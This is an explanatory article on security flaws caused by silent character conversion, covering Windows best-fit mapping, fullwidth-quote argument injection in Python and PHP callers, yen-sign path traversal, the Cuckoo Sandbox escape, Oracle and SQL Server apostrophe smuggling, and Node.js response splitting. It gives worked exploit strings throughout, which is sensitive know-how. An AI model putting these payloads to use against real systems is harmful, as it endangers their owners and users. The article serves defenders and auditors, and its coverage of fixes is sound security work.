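- A quotation mark opens a quoted part and the next one closes it. Neither becomes part of the argument.
- Inside a quoted part, two quotation marks in a row stand for one literal mark.
- If the string ends before a quoted part is closed, the last argument consists of everything read so far.
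- Backslashes are ordinary characters unless they come immediately before a quotation mark.

If *n* backslashes come directly before a quotation mark, the program keeps *n*/2 of them, rounded down. The quotation mark is literal if *n* is odd and opens or closes a quoted part if *n* is even.

| Backslashes before the mark | Backslashes kept | Quotation mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | opens or closes |
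| 1 | 0 | literal |
| 2 | 1 | opens or closes |
| 3 | 1 | literal |

A calling program has to apply these rules in reverse. Microsoft's *Everyone quotes command line arguments the wrong way* explains that the usual mistake is to put quotation marks around an argument without handling the ones inside it. Python and PHP avoid this mistake. Python escapes the inner marks and adds extra backslashes where the rules require them. PHP's escapeshellarg function replaces each inner mark with a space, puts quotation marks around the result and also handles backslashes.

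### Fullwidth quotation marks

Suppose a Python program starts show.exe with one argument, `report＂ ＂--verbose`. The two quotation marks are fullwidth (U+FF02), and the space between them is ordinary. Show.exe is an invented program with a normal C main function, and its `--verbose` option only makes it print more detail. The machine uses code page 1252.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Argument in Python's list | `report＂ ＂--verbose` |
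| Command line that Python builds | `show.exe "report＂ ＂--verbose"` |
| Command line after best-fit mapping | `show.exe "report" "--verbose"` |
| First argument that show.exe receives | `report` |
| Second argument that show.exe receives | `--verbose` |

Python adds the outer quotation marks because the argument contains a space. It adds no backslash, since there is no ordinary quotation mark inside to escape. This is correct under Microsoft's rules. A program that retrieved the string through GetCommandLineW would receive one argument, identical to the one in Python's list.

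Show.exe uses the ANSI function, whose conversion leaves the string with four ordinary quotation marks instead of two. The first converted mark closes the quoted part that Python opened. The space is now outside any quoted part, so it ends the argument. The second converted mark opens a new quoted part, which Python's closing mark ends. `--verbose` is now at the start of an argument instead of in the middle of one, so it has become an option.

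The attempt fails with ordinary quotation marks in the same places, because Python builds `show.exe "report\" \"--verbose"`. Each inner mark has one backslash before it, an odd number, so show.exe treats it as a literal character. The space stays inside the quoted part, and the program receives one argument.

PHP handles the fullwidth version no better than Python. Its function replaces ordinary quotation marks with spaces but leaves fullwidth ones unchanged, and it adds the same outer marks as Python. The string is therefore the same as Python's from the second stage onward.

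### A yen sign on code page 932

On a Japanese machine, fullwidth quotation marks are harmless, but the yen sign (U+00A5) becomes a backslash. Suppose the single argument is `tag¥" draft`, with an ordinary quotation mark.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Argument in Python's list | `tag¥" draft` |
| Command line that Python builds | `show.exe "tag¥\" draft"` |
| Command line after best-fit mapping | `show.exe "tag\\" draft"` |
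| First argument that show.exe receives | `tag\` |
| Second argument that show.exe receives | `draft` |

Python does escape this quotation mark by putting a backslash before it. Conversion then adds a second backslash in front of the first. Because the number of backslashes is now even, show.exe keeps one and treats the quotation mark as the end of the quoted part. The space after it separates two arguments. Python's last quotation mark opens another quoted part, which ends with the string.

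The won sign does the same on the Korean code page, 949. Neither currency sign can split an argument without a quotation mark, so Tsai and Splitline list argument splitting on Japanese and Korean machines as possible only with certain limitations.

This exact example would not work through PHP, which would replace the inner quotation mark with a space. But PHP still adds a mark at the end of every argument, and a yen sign can act on that one. Take two arguments, `tag¥` and `new draft`. PHP puts quotation marks around each:

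`show.exe "tag¥" "new draft"`

After conversion on code page 932, the string is:

`show.exe "tag\" "new draft"`

Under Microsoft's rules, the quotation mark after the backslash is now literal, so the quoted part continues to the next quotation mark, which PHP added to open the second argument. The words `new draft` are then outside the quotes, and the space between them ends the first argument. Show.exe still receives two arguments, but they are `tag" new` and `draft`, so text from the middle of PHP's second argument now starts an argument.

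### Why better escaping does not help

A correct escaping function satisfies a simple condition. If *a* is a list of arguments, then splitting the string that the function builds from it must give the same list back:

split(escape(*a*)) = *a*.

Python's function meets this condition in both examples. But a program that uses an ANSI function computes

split(T(escape(*a*))),

where T is the conversion. T runs after the caller has finished, so the result need not be *a*.

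The caller could try to allow for T by putting a backslash before each fullwidth quotation mark as well. In the first example, Python would then build `show.exe "report\＂ \＂--verbose"`. Show.exe would convert the marks to ordinary ones, and the backslashes would keep them inside a single argument, as intended. But a program that uses the wide function would not convert the marks. Neither backslash would come before an ordinary quotation mark, so the program would treat both as text and receive an argument with two extra characters. No command line delivers this text correctly to both kinds of program, and a caller usually does not know which kind it is starting.

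Tsai and Splitline conclude that no programming language's standard library can fully stop the attack, and they name PHP, Python, Node.js, Rust and Go. Their conclusion is right about escaping, but a library could still refuse to pass on any character that might become a quotation mark or a backslash. It would then also refuse those characters for programs that would have read them correctly.

Some programs treat lookalikes as metacharacters even when Windows does not convert them. Hexacorn's *Adding character(s) to Command Line processing* (2024) lists PowerShell and certutil, a Microsoft tool for managing certificates, among the programs that accept characters such as long dashes and curly quotation marks in place of the plain ones. Using a wide function does not prevent this, because the program's own code makes the substitution. The substitution is meant to help people who paste text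 from a document, while Hexacorn is concerned with security software that looks for known patterns in command lines.

### ElFinder, Excel and sqldiff

An attacker needs to get text into another program's command line, and file names are an obvious way to do it. Collin uses them as the example in *crt*, which describes a change to the start-up code of the mingw-w64 compiler tools. Windows forbids ordinary quotation marks, slashes and backslashes in file names but allows the fullwidth versions.

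ElFinder is a PHP file manager that runs on a web server and lets people handle their files in a browser. By default, it can also pack files into archives. To make a tar archive on Windows, it runs the system's own tar.exe with the archive's name as an argument. ElFinder's developers correctly used escapeshellarg on every argument. But tar.exe retrieves its command line in the server's code page, so an archive name with fullwidth quotation marks can split into several arguments. One of tar's options names another program to start, and Tsai and Splitline used it to open the calculator on a server with code page 1252. If the server's code page converts fullwidth quotation marks, an attacker who can name an archive can run any program on the server, even if they should only be able to manage files.

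ElFinder escapes its arguments properly, and nobody outside the machine can reach tar.exe directly, so neither component looks wrong on its own. Tsai and Splitline found similar pairs on desktop computers. TortoiseGit, which manages versions of source code, passes a project's address to a modified copy of the program plink, and a malicious address can make it run code. RStudio, a statistics program, starts Subversion in the current project's folder, and the attack is in the folder's name.

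Excel can be attacked without another such program, because Windows itself builds the command line. When somebody double-clicks a file, Windows looks up which program opens files of that type and starts it with the file's name as an argument. Excel read that argument in the code page, so fullwidth quotation marks in a spreadsheet's name could split the name into several arguments. Microsoft accepted this flaw, CVE-2024-49026, in July 2024, after closing two earlier reports.

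Tsai and Splitline found no option in Excel that runs a program directly, so they made one of the new arguments the address of a file on a server they controlled. Windows tried to log in to that server with the victim's account, and they forwarded the login to another machine on the victim's network, which accepted it as genuine. From there they could run code. This attack requires more than the one on ElFinder, because the victim has to open the file and the network has to accept forwarded logins. According to Tsai and Splitline, however, neither the label that Windows attaches to downloaded files nor Protected View, Office's read-only mode for such files, prevents it.

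The most recent of these cases is in sqldiff.exe, a command-line tool from the SQLite developers that shows the differences between two database files. NVD's *CVE-2025-71316 Detail* attributes the flaw to the way the C runtime converts Unicode text to a code page. The conversion can turn an argument that should name a file into an option, and one of sqldiff's options loads a DLL, a file of program code. If an attacker can influence the file name, sqldiff may therefore run the attacker's code.

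The developers fixed sqldiff on 26 December 2025, and CISA published the flaw on 4 June 2026. CISA credits Vincent55 with the discovery, and its advisory, which appears in GCVE's *VA-26-155-01* (2026), cites the WorstFit slides and Microsoft's warning about GetCommandLineA. The problem turned up in a well-maintained project a year after the research was public.

The published severity of 9.2 out of 10 depends on an assumption about who can reach the command line. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-71316* (2026) shows first-day scores of 7.8 and 7.3, under two versions of the CVSS scale, based on an attacker who already had an account on the machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71316* (2026) gives the later scores of 9.8 and 9.2, based on an attacker who comes over the network and has no account. Sqldiff is not a network service, so the higher scores fit only if some other program passes it text from strangers, as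 ElFinder does with tar.

CISA also rates how attackers could use a flaw in practice, and its ratings for sqldiff and PHP-CGI differ widely. For sqldiff, GCVE records that a demonstration of the attack exists and that attackers cannot easily automate it. For the PHP-CGI flaw, CVE-2024-4577, CISA recorded active attacks within days of the fix and judged that attackers could automate them. PHP-CGI was exposed to anyone who could send a web request, whereas an attack on sqldiff must be tailored to the program that calls it.

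## File names and environment variables

Besides command lines, best-fit mapping affects the file names, folder names and environment variables that a program gets through ANSI functions. Tsai and Splitline call attacks through file names "filename smuggling" and attacks through environment variables "environment variable confusion". Functions that read the registry, where Windows keeps its settings, also convert text, but Tsai and Splitline had not yet found a program that attackers could exploit through them.

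### Separators in file names

A name from a Windows folder listing can refer to something outside that folder, though a programmer may assume otherwise because Windows forbids slashes and backslashes in file names. The name may contain a yen sign, a won sign or a fullwidth slash, and Windows converts each of these to a real separator on some code pages.

Suppose a program on a Japanese machine keeps one customer's files in `C:\uploads\17`. The customer has stored a file there named `..¥..¥keys.txt`, using other software that calls wide functions.

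1. The program lists the folder with FindFirstFileA. Windows converts the name to code page 932, so the program receives `..\..\keys.txt`.
2. The program adds the name to the folder's path, which gives `C:\uploads\17\..\..\keys.txt`.
3. The program asks Windows to open this path. Windows goes up two folders and opens `C:\keys.txt`.

The program has left its own folder, which is called path traversal or directory traversal. The validator here is Windows' own rule about file names. Windows applies it to the original name, but the program uses the converted one.

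Hasegawa (2008) illustrated this attack with a folder, `C:\temp`, whose contents seemed to include `..\` and `..\..\Windows`. A person might not notice anything odd about such names on a Japanese machine, because it displays the backslash as a yen sign. Tsai and Splitline used the fullwidth backslash to extend the attack to most other languages, though their list for this attack does not include the Chinese code pages.

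A file name can have the same effect when it is passed on a command line. XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, had a best-fit flaw (CVE-2024-47611) that allowed argument injection and directory traversal.

### d8, mruby and Cuckoo Sandbox

The d8 developer shell for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, finds the current folder with GetCurrentDirectoryA, so starting it in a folder with a suitable name can make it open a file elsewhere. Tsai and Splitline used this to reach `win.ini`, a Windows settings file. Mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, has a similar flaw in Dir.getwd, which gets the current folder from the C runtime.

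Tsai and Splitline describe both cases as bugs rather than real vulnerabilities. Anyone who can choose the folder in which d8 starts can usually open the same files without d8. Still, the two cases suggest an addition to *Windows usermode*, Trail of Bits' checklist for software auditors. It recommends looking for ANSI functions that take paths, such as CreateFileA, and could also include those that return paths, which led to the bugs in d8 and mruby.

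The flaw in Cuckoo Sandbox is more serious because it lets malware reach outside the machine meant to contain it. Cuckoo automatically analyses suspicious files by running each one in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, to keep it from harming the host, the computer that runs Cuckoo. It then copies the results to the host, including logs, network traffic and any files the sample created.

Tsai and Splitline wrote a sample that only created an empty file. The file's name consisted of `AAAA`, five pairs of dots, `conf` and `cuckoo.conf`, separated by yen signs. The sample used a wide function, so the yen signs stayed intact inside the virtual machine. When a user of Cuckoo's web interface clicked to download the empty file, Python on the host used a path with backslashes in place of the yen signs. That path led up through the host's folders to Cuckoo's configuration file, which was sent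 instead. Tsai and Splitline used information obtained this way to work out a PIN for Flask, a Python framework for web services, and could then run their own code on the host.

The attacker needs to download files from the web interface as well as submit a sample. This is realistic for a service open to outsiders, but less so when only a company's own analysts use Cuckoo.

The host must also run Windows, which is probably unusual. Cuckoo Sandbox's *Preparing the Host* suggests GNU/Linux, and the Windows 7 part of its *Requirements* contains only the words "To be documented". An official fix for Windows hosts is unlikely, because the developers describe version 2 as unmaintained and the code has been read-only since April 2021.

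### Python before and after PEP 529

Cuckoo was vulnerable because of how Python 2 handles paths. A Python program can represent a path as either a Unicode string or a byte string. Older versions of Python passed Unicode paths to the wide functions and byte paths to the ANSI functions.

In Python 2, ordinary strings are bytes, so a program could easily use the ANSI functions without its author choosing to. In Python 3 they are Unicode, so before version 3.6 a program was exposed only when it used bytes for its paths. Cuckoo's developers fully supported only Python 2.7 and had listed Python 3 as a low-priority task.

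*PEP 529* (Dower, 2016), a formal proposal to change Python, demonstrated the problem with a file whose name contained U+AB00. A search with a Unicode pattern returned the correct name. The same search with a byte pattern returned `test?.txt`, and opening that name failed with a "file not found" error. That error at least alerts the programmer, but a character with a best-fit replacement can be more dangerous because the converted name may belong to another existing file, as it did in Cuckoo.

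Python's developers had discouraged byte paths on Windows since version 3.3. But programmers who wrote mainly for UNIX-like systems preferred them, since file names on those systems are bytes and Python can pass them on without loss. Dower wanted such code to work on Windows too, and therefore rejected making byte paths an error. Dower also rejected a strict conversion to the code page, which would have reported characters the code page lacked but still left programs unable to open files with those characters in their names.

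Since version 3.6, Python has called only the wide functions for paths. If a program passes a path as bytes, Python converts between UTF-16 and UTF-8, which loses nothing in a valid name. This change applies the third of the four repairs, which is to remove the lossy conversion.

Dower argued for the change to prevent data loss and improve portability, not for security, but it also closed this route for attackers eight years before the WorstFit talk. A compatibility setting can restore the old conversion. The change covers only the paths that Python itself handles, not the command lines of programs it starts, such as wget.

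### Request data in environment variables

PATH_INFO, like QUERY_STRING, is an environment variable that a web server sets for a CGI program. *CGI Version 1.1* (Robinson and Coar, 2004) defines it as any part of the path that comes after the program's name. If a visitor requests `/cgi.pl/reports/may`, where `cgi.pl` is a Perl program, PATH_INFO is `/reports/may`, and the program can use it to choose a page.

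The server decodes PATH_INFO, unlike QUERY_STRING, which stayed percent-encoded in the earlier attack on PHP-CGI (CVE-2024-4577). PATH_INFO can therefore contain non-ASCII characters, and a program that reads it with getenv or GetEnvironmentVariableA on Windows gets the converted version.

Robinson and Coar leave the treatment of non-ASCII characters in the path to each system. They give details for AmigaDOS, UNIX and systems that use IBM's EBCDIC character set, but not for Windows. They say the server and the program need not handle paths the same way, although they suggest that server authors may want to make them consistent.

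### "àdmin" on code page 1250

Suppose the Perl program has an administration page at `/cgi.pl/admin`. The site's developer protects it with an Apache rule that denies any request whose path contains `/admin`, and adds no check to the program itself.

An Apache rule is meant to block `/admin`, but a visitor requests `/cgi.pl/%E0dmin`. `%E0` stands for `à` (U+00E0), so the rule doesn't match. Apache sets `PATH_INFO` to `/àdmin` and starts the program. Code page 1250, used for Central European languages, has no `à`, so Windows replaces it with `a`. Perl then reads `/admin` and returns the page that the rule should have blocked.

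Tsai and Splitline call this example hypothetical and name no real site or product with the flaw. It would not work on code page 1252, because that code page includes à and Perl would receive `/àdmin` unchanged. But the kind of replacement it depends on is common. Hasegawa had already shown seven capital letters, from À to Æ, becoming A.

### Paths outside the website in PHP-CGI

Tsai and Splitline found a real flaw of this general type in PHP-CGI. When a visitor requests `/index.php/foo/bar`, the server may give php-cgi an environment variable containing a combined path such as `C:\www\index.php\foo\bar`. The script is `index.php` and `\foo\bar` is extra information for it, but the variable does not mark the boundary between them, so php-cgi has to find it.

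An attacker might try to exploit this by putting `../../` after the script's name, but the server checks the path first, as Robinson and Coar advise, and resolves or rejects the dots. On a Japanese machine, the attacker can write `..¥..¥` instead. The server treats this as ordinary text in the extra path, but php-cgi reads it as `..\..\`, which leads out of the website's folder.

What the attacker can learn depends on the server:

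| Server | If the file exists | If it does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Apache | PHP reports "No input file specified" | PHP shows the normal page |
| IIS with PHP's doc_root setting | PHP includes the file's contents | not described |

On Apache, the attacker can check whether one particular file exists with each request. This might reveal which software is installed, but not what any file contains. On IIS, Microsoft's web server, the attacker can read files if the administrator has set doc_root, which tells PHP where its scripts are. PHP also runs any PHP code in a file it includes, so an attacker who can get code into a file on the server might be able to run it.

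Tsai and Splitline consider this scenario rare in real applications and classify it as more of a bug than a vulnerability. Their classification reflects how few servers they think are exposed. Reading arbitrary files on one of those servers would still be serious.

The server also limits which characters an attacker can use. According to Tsai and Splitline, Apache can pass on only characters up to U+00FF, which include à and the yen sign but not the won sign or any fullwidth character. They found that the fullwidth backslash works on IIS, so machines set to most other languages are exposed there. Apache's limit probably explains why they rate CGI attacks as fully possible on Japanese machines but only partly possible on Korean ones.

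Robinson and Coar's specification advises CGI programs, as well as servers, to remove `..` from a path or refuse the request. Following this advice might have prevented the flaw, because a check in php-cgi would run after the conversion and could catch the yen-sign version if it treated backslashes as separators.

### Changed separators and changed words

In the file-name attacks, a character that was part of a name becomes a separator, which gives it a grammatical role. A character also gains a grammatical role in the PHP-CGI flaw, even though the text arrives in an environment variable. In the "àdmin" example, one ordinary letter becomes another. Neither `/àdmin` nor `/admin` contains an unexpected metacharacter, and `/admin` is a valid path. The attack works only because Apache's rule compares the path with a particular word.

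Such a rule is harder to repair by adding to a list of forbidden text. To block unwanted separators, a validator needs to know which characters become a slash or a backslash, and there are only a few on each code page. To protect a word, it needs to know every character that can become any of the word's letters. If the letters have *k*₁, *k*₂, … *k*ₙ such lookalikes, the number of altered spellings is

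(1 + *k*₁)(1 + *k*₂) … (1 + *k*ₙ) − 1.

If three letters in a word each have two lookalikes, the word has at least 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 altered spellings. These numbers can differ on another code page.

Escaping does not help either, because there is no metacharacter to escape. Passing the text separately does not help because PATH_INFO is already a separate variable. The Perl program could check the path after reading it, or read it through a wide function. The developer could also replace the Apache rule with a list of permitted ASCII paths. Best-fit mapping does not change ASCII characters, so these paths would reach Perl unchanged, and Apache would refuse `/àdmin` because it is not on the list. However, the site could no longer use addresses with accented letters.

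## Databases, web servers and other software that changes characters

Silent conversion also happens in software that never calls a Windows ANSI function. Databases, web servers and programming languages convert text, and they differ in how they handle characters that the target encoding can't represent.

| What the conversion does | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes a similar character | ÿ in an Oracle database | Y |
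| Substitutes a question mark | ♥ in a MySQL column limited to ASCII | ? |
| Deletes or truncates | č (U+010D) in a web request from Node.js 8 | byte 0D, a line-ending character |

The type of conversion determines which characters an attacker can produce. Substituting similar characters can produce many metacharacters, but only from the lookalikes that the software converts. Replacing characters missing from the target character set produces only question marks, but almost any missing character will work. Cutting characters down to one byte can produce every ASCII character, including the invisible ones that control a connection.

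### Oracle and the letter ÿ

Oracle's PL/SQL Gateway let website visitors run procedures (named pieces of code) stored in a database. At first, visitors could run any procedure whose name they knew if the database permitted it. In 2001 Oracle added an exclusion list, which made the gateway refuse requests for names that matched patterns such as `SYS.*`. SYS is the database's most powerful account.

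Litchfield (2004), in *Oracle Character Conversion Bugs*, got past the list by asking for `S%FFS`. The byte FF is ÿ in ISO 8859-1, the database's character set. The gateway found no match for `SÿS` in its list and passed the request on. The database then changed ÿ to Y and ran the forbidden procedure. To confirm the change, Litchfield sent five FF bytes, and the database returned an error about an unknown name, `YYYYY`. This happened on Linux as well as Windows.

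Litchfield did not explain why the database produced Y. The cause was probably capitalization, since Oracle normally converts names to capitals and ISO 8859-1 contains ÿ but not its capital, Ÿ. Code page 1252 does contain Ÿ, as byte 9F. When Litchfield set the web server to that code page and sent 9F, the web server itself changed the character to Y, and the request again got past the list.

As in the "àdmin" example, the conversion produced a forbidden word rather than a metacharacter. *The History of the Oracle PLSQL Gateway Flaw* (Litchfield, 2006) describes other weaknesses in the exclusion list. In 2001, an encoded line break before the name was enough to bypass it. Oracle patched that, but ÿ could still be used to bypass the list. Oracle then patched the ÿ bypass and declined to repair flaws in some of the procedures behind the gateway, on the grounds that nobody could now reach them.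 Eleven minutes after reading Oracle's email, Litchfield found that putting SYS in double quotation marks also bypassed the list. A patch in July 2005 failed as well.

Only the ÿ bypass depended on a character conversion. The line-break and quotation-mark bypasses worked because the gateway compared spellings, while the database applied its own rules about what counts as a name. Litchfield therefore wanted a list of permitted names instead. For example, a bank whose web application was a single package called "banking" could accept only requests that start with that name. Litchfield had been asking Oracle to make this change for four years.

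### Fullwidth text and traffic scanners

In May 2007, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, published *HTTP content scanning systems full-width/half-width Unicode encoding bypass*. It warned about security products that inspect web traffic for attacks before it reaches a server. Many of these products failed to recognize attacks written in fullwidth characters.

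The attack used Microsoft's own notation, in which `%u` and four hexadecimal digits stand for a code point, so the fullwidth less-than sign is `%uff1c`. Ozavci (2007), in *GS07-01 Full-Width and Half-Width Unicode Encoding IDS/IPS/WAF Bypass Vulnerability*, wrote that Microsoft's web server and .NET handled such text correctly but most scanners did not. A scanner that searched for `<script`, the start of a piece of JavaScript in a web page, would miss `%uff1cscript`, although the application behind the scanner might receive an ordinary `<`.

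In 2001, CERT/CC reported that some intrusion detectors could not decode the `%u` notation at all. By 2007 the web firewall ModSecurity could decode it on request, but its decoder could not handle fullwidth characters, according to Trustwave's *ModSecurity Rule for Full-width/Half-width Unicode Evasion Detection*. Trustwave responded with a rule that rejects any request containing `%uff` and two more digits. This is simpler than imitating Microsoft's conversion, and it would affect few legitimate visitors, since hardly any software outside Microsoft's used the notation.

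Of the 95 vendors on CERT/CC's list, eight were affected, including Cisco and McAfee, twelve were not, and the status of the rest was unknown. Some of the known results are doubtful. CERT/CC listed the intrusion detector Snort as unaffected, but Secure Computing, another vendor on the list, said one of its products contained a vulnerable version of Snort.

Microsoft also counted as unaffected, because the warning covered scanners, not the software that converted the text. Robert (2007), in *Widescale Unicode Encoding Implementation Flaw Discovered*, pointed out that someone had reported the same behaviour in ASP.NET, Microsoft's web platform, in 2004. Microsoft chose then to publish guidance instead of a security bulletin.

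### SQL Smuggling

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL, which puts text values between apostrophes. If a program pastes a visitor's input into a command, an apostrophe in the input can end the value early, and the database will treat the rest of the input as part of the command. This is called SQL injection. A common defence is to double every apostrophe in the input, because SQL treats two in a row as one literal apostrophe.

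Douglen (2007), in *SQL Smuggling*, described a way around this defence that uses U+02BC, the modifier letter apostrophe. It looks like an ordinary apostrophe (U+0027) but has no role in SQL. Douglen's example is a web page that calls a procedure in the database:

1. The page searches the input for U+0027. The attacker has used U+02BC, so the page finds nothing to reject or double.
2. The page passes the input to the procedure as a parameter of type varchar, which usually holds text in a code page. The database converts U+02BC to U+0027.
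3. The procedure pastes the parameter between two apostrophes in a new SQL command and runs it. The converted apostrophe ends the value, and whatever follows it becomes SQL.

The attack works even if the page passes the input separately from the command, which is the standard protection against SQL injection. That protects only the first command, and the procedure then builds a second one out of text.

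Douglen confirmed the conversion in Microsoft's SQL Server 2005 and thought that old versions of a Java library for MySQL had done it too. He acknowledged that the attack needs specific circumstances and that an application built according to best practice would probably be safe, but he had seen many applications that had not been built that way.

Douglen's definition of SQL Smuggling also includes attacks in which no character changes. For example, MySQL also treats an apostrophe as literal when a backslash precedes it. If an attacker types `\'` and the program doubles the apostrophe, the result is `\''`. The backslash makes the first apostrophe literal, but the second one still ends the value.

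### An apostrophe in SQL Server's own code

Eighteen years later, Microsoft fixed a flaw of this kind in code it had written for SQL Server itself. The flaw, CVE-2025-53727, was in sys.sp_dbmmonitorupdate, a procedure that Microsoft had signed. It records the state of database mirroring, which keeps a second copy of a database on another server. The procedure's only parameter is `@database_name`, which has a Unicode type. To get the latest figures, it calls a second procedure by building a command as text and running it. The finder's account, published by the database-tool company Redgate, shows the relevant code:

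1. `@command char(256)` declares a variable for the finished command. The type char, like varchar, holds text in a code page.
2. `replace(@database_name, N'''', N'''''')` doubles every apostrophe in the name. The code contains so many because SQL needs a pair for each literal apostrophe and another around the whole value. The first value is thus one apostrophe and the second is two. The N marks a value as Unicode.
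3. `set @command =` stores the command, which consists of the second procedure's name, an apostrophe, the result of step 2, and `',0,0`. The assembled text is still Unicode, so SQL Server has to convert it to fit the variable. It does this without a warning.
4. `exec (@command)` runs the stored text as SQL.

Suppose that somebody has named a database `Salesʼ; print 1 --`, using U+02BC. The command `print 1` only displays a number.

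| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Name after step 2 | `Salesʼ; print 1 --` |
| Assembled command, before conversion | `sys.sp_dbmmonitorresults 'Salesʼ; print 1 --',0,0` |
| Contents of `@command` | `sys.sp_dbmmonitorresults 'Sales'; print 1 --',0,0` |

Step 2 changes nothing because the name contains no ordinary apostrophe (U+0027). The conversion in step 3 creates one, which closes the value after `Sales`. The semicolon then ends the first command, and `print 1` becomes a second command. The two hyphens start a comment, so SQL Server ignores the leftover `',0,0`. If the name had contained an ordinary apostrophe from the start, step 2 would have doubled it, and the whole name would have stayed inside the value.

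Microsoft repaired the procedure by changing the type of `@command` from `char(256)` to `nvarchar(4000)`. The new type holds Unicode, so U+02BC stays unchanged and the doubling in step 2 is enough. This is the third of the four repairs, removing the conversion.

The flaw was hard to exploit. The procedure runs only if the caller belongs to sysadmin, the server's highest role, and a sysadmin can already run any SQL. The malicious name must also belong to a real database, and creating one requires permission. The finder still gives three reasons to take the flaw seriously. An intruder with sysadmin rights could use it to hide commands from logs that exclude Microsoft's own procedures. A cloud provider might let less privileged customers run the procedure. A scheduled job might also run it from a powerful account on a database whose name someone else chose.

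The official record, MITRE's *Microsoft SQL Server Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists the privileges an attacker needs as low. That low requirement is hard to reconcile with the sysadmin check, unless Microsoft had something like the scheduled job in mind. The record also includes CISA's assessment, made on the day of publication, that nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw.

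### Were the filters simply broken?

When Douglen announced the paper on the security mailing list Bugtraq in September 2008, two readers objected. The first, who signed as Tim, wrote that the paper only outlined ways to bypass "broken data validation routines". Tim argued that programmers should use the database's own means of separating text from commands rather than rely on rejecting bad input, because legitimate names such as O'Leary contain apostrophes. Tim would regard any SQL injection that still worked as a vulnerability in the database, not a new class of attack. O'Leary-Steele (2008), in *RE: SQL Smuggling*, agreed that nothing in the paper was new and suggested calling it "Bypassing Broken Input Validation Filters".

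They had reason to question the attack's novelty. Ivaldi (2008), in *Re: SQL Smuggling*, linked it to the Oracle case, which Litchfield had published almost three years before Douglen's paper. Douglen's example also fits the description of a broken filter fairly well, since the web page checked for apostrophes before another program converted the text.

The 2025 flaw fits it less well. Microsoft's procedure encoded the name according to SQL's own rule, which is close to what Tim recommended, and did not check for bad input. The encoding took place inside the database that would run the command, and it was correct for the text as it stood. The fault was in the type of the variable that received the result, so Microsoft's repair did not need to change the encoding.

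The procedure should never have built a command out of text, and passing the name as a separate parameter would have avoided the problem. But that mistake doesn't make the filter "broken", since a programmer who checked only the line that doubles apostrophes would find nothing wrong with it. Tim's other remark applies better, because an attacker could inject SQL despite the database's own encoding, and Microsoft did treat this as a vulnerability in SQL Server.

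Microsoft fixed one procedure but left the conversion in place. *The SQL Server Unicode problem* (Zanni, 2026) tested SQL Server 2016 and 2019 on a French system and found that SQL Server uses best-fit mapping to convert characters a column cannot hold, with no setting to reject them instead.

Choosing a Unicode column does not always prevent conversion. Zanni inserted a fullwidth less-than sign into such a column and got back an ordinary `<` because the value in the command lacked an N prefix. Without that prefix, SQL Server treats the value as code-page text and converts it before storing it, whatever the column's type.

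According to Zanni, 22 characters become `<` under best-fit mapping, compared with two under Unicode compatibility normalization. In one test, Zanni wrote a script tag with lookalike angle brackets. PHP's function for escaping HTML did not change them, and a varchar column then converted them to real angle brackets. A web page that displayed the stored text without escaping it again would run the script.

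### Question marks in MySQL

If SQL Server finds no best-fit replacement, it stores a question mark. MySQL can do the same only when its strict mode is off. In *What could go wrong when MySQL strict SQL mode is off?*, Zanni (2025) tried to store "I ♥ Unicode" in an ASCII column. With strict mode on, MySQL reported an error and stored nothing. With it off, MySQL stored "I ? Unicode" and issued only a warning, which a program can easily ignore.

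Strict mode is on by default in current versions of MySQL, but Zanni warns that packages such as XAMPP and the installers of some web applications may turn it off without telling the administrator.

A question mark seems a safe replacement because it looks like an error and resembles nothing in the original. But it has a grammatical role in several kinds of text:

| Where the stored text goes | What a question mark does there |
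|---|---|
| A UNIX command line | Stands for any single character in a file name |
| A regular expression (a search pattern) | Makes the preceding item optional |
| A web address | Begins the list of parameters |
| A PHP file | Helps form `<?php`, which starts a block of code |

Zanni's examples assume that an application accepts only letters and digits, but allows letters from any script. The phonetic symbol ʭ (U+02AD) is a letter, so it passes, and an ASCII column turns it into a question mark. The user name `norajʭdebug` is therefore stored as `noraj?debug`. If another part of the application builds a web address from the user name, that address has a parameter called debug.

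In another example, a website gives each stored file a long random name that nobody can guess. An attacker requests a file whose name has ʭ in place of every letter and digit. After conversion the name consists of question marks and hyphens, and a UNIX shell expands it to every file name that fits the pattern. The attack works only if a program passes the converted name to a shell without quoting it, which would be a mistake even without the conversion. Zanni constructed these cases and did not report finding them in real products.

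The Windows flag WC_NO_BEST_FIT_CHARS carries the same risk. If a program uses question marks as wildcards, the flag makes an attack easier, because nearly every character outside the code page then becomes a question mark.

### WordPress comments cut short

For a long time, MySQL's only version of UTF-8 was a character set called utf8, now utf8mb3, which stores at most three bytes per character. Code points above U+FFFF, which include most emoji, need four bytes in UTF-8. When strict mode was off and a four-byte character arrived, MySQL removed that character and everything after it.

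WordPress, the website software, turned strict mode off during installation. According to Zanni, a researcher who published as Cedric's Cruft combined these behaviours in 2014 to attack WordPress through its comments. A comment could leave a script in the site's pages, and the script would then run in other visitors' browsers.

Truncation can make a checked comment dangerous even though it adds no characters, because HTML depends on pairs, such as an opening and a closing quotation mark. A comment can have all its pairs when WordPress checks it and lose a closing quotation mark when MySQL cuts it short. The browser then reads on to the next quotation mark on the page, which may be in a different comment. A table of dangerous substitutions would miss this, as it would miss "deXlete".

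### Characters cut to one byte

Some software truncates each character instead of the whole text. JavaScript and Java both store text as 16-bit units. If a program writes each unit as a single byte and keeps only the lower half, the conversion is

T(*c*) = *c* mod 256.

The letter č is U+010D, so it becomes the byte 0D. For each byte, 255 other 16-bit values end in the same two hexadecimal digits, although not all of them are characters. This gives an attacker far more characters to choose from than best-fit mapping does, and a character doesn't have to look like the one it becomes.

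The bytes 0D and 0A are especially useful to an attacker. Together they end a line in HTTP, the protocol of the web, and an empty line ends a message's headers, the lines of information at its start. In early 2016, Klein's *HTTP Response Splitting in Node.js* showed how to insert these bytes into responses from Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Node.js removed 0D and 0A from header values to prevent this, but it did so while the text was still Unicode. If the response had no body, Node.js then cut each character to one byte. Klein's test server copied a language setting from the web address into a redirect. By putting č and Ċ (U+010A) in that setting, Klein ended the real response early and added a second one containing a page the attacker chose. Node.js released a fix on 9 February, 19 days after Klein's report.

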